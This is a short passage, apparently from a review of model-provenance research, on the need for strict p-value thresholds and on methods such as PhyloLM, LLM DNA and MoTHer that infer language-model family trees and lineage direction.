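A strict threshold is still necessary when p-values are exact. Someone who tests 1,000 unrelated models and accuses every one with a p-value below 0.01 will make about ten false accusations.

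Researchers have also built family trees of models from their outputs. *PhyloLM* (2024) uses a method from genetics to group language models by the similarity of their answers. It recovered the correct tree for five related models, but placed the root incorrectly when the prompts were about code. *LLM DNA* (2025) builds a similar tree without using release dates, and the result broadly follows the development of known model families, such as the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

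Similarity is the same in both directions, so these trees need outside information to tell ancestor from descendant. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) likewise contrasts an existing black-box test, which yields undirected links, with MoTHer, which yields directed links but requires the weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test can suggest a direction without the suspect model's weights, because it starts from a record of one training run.
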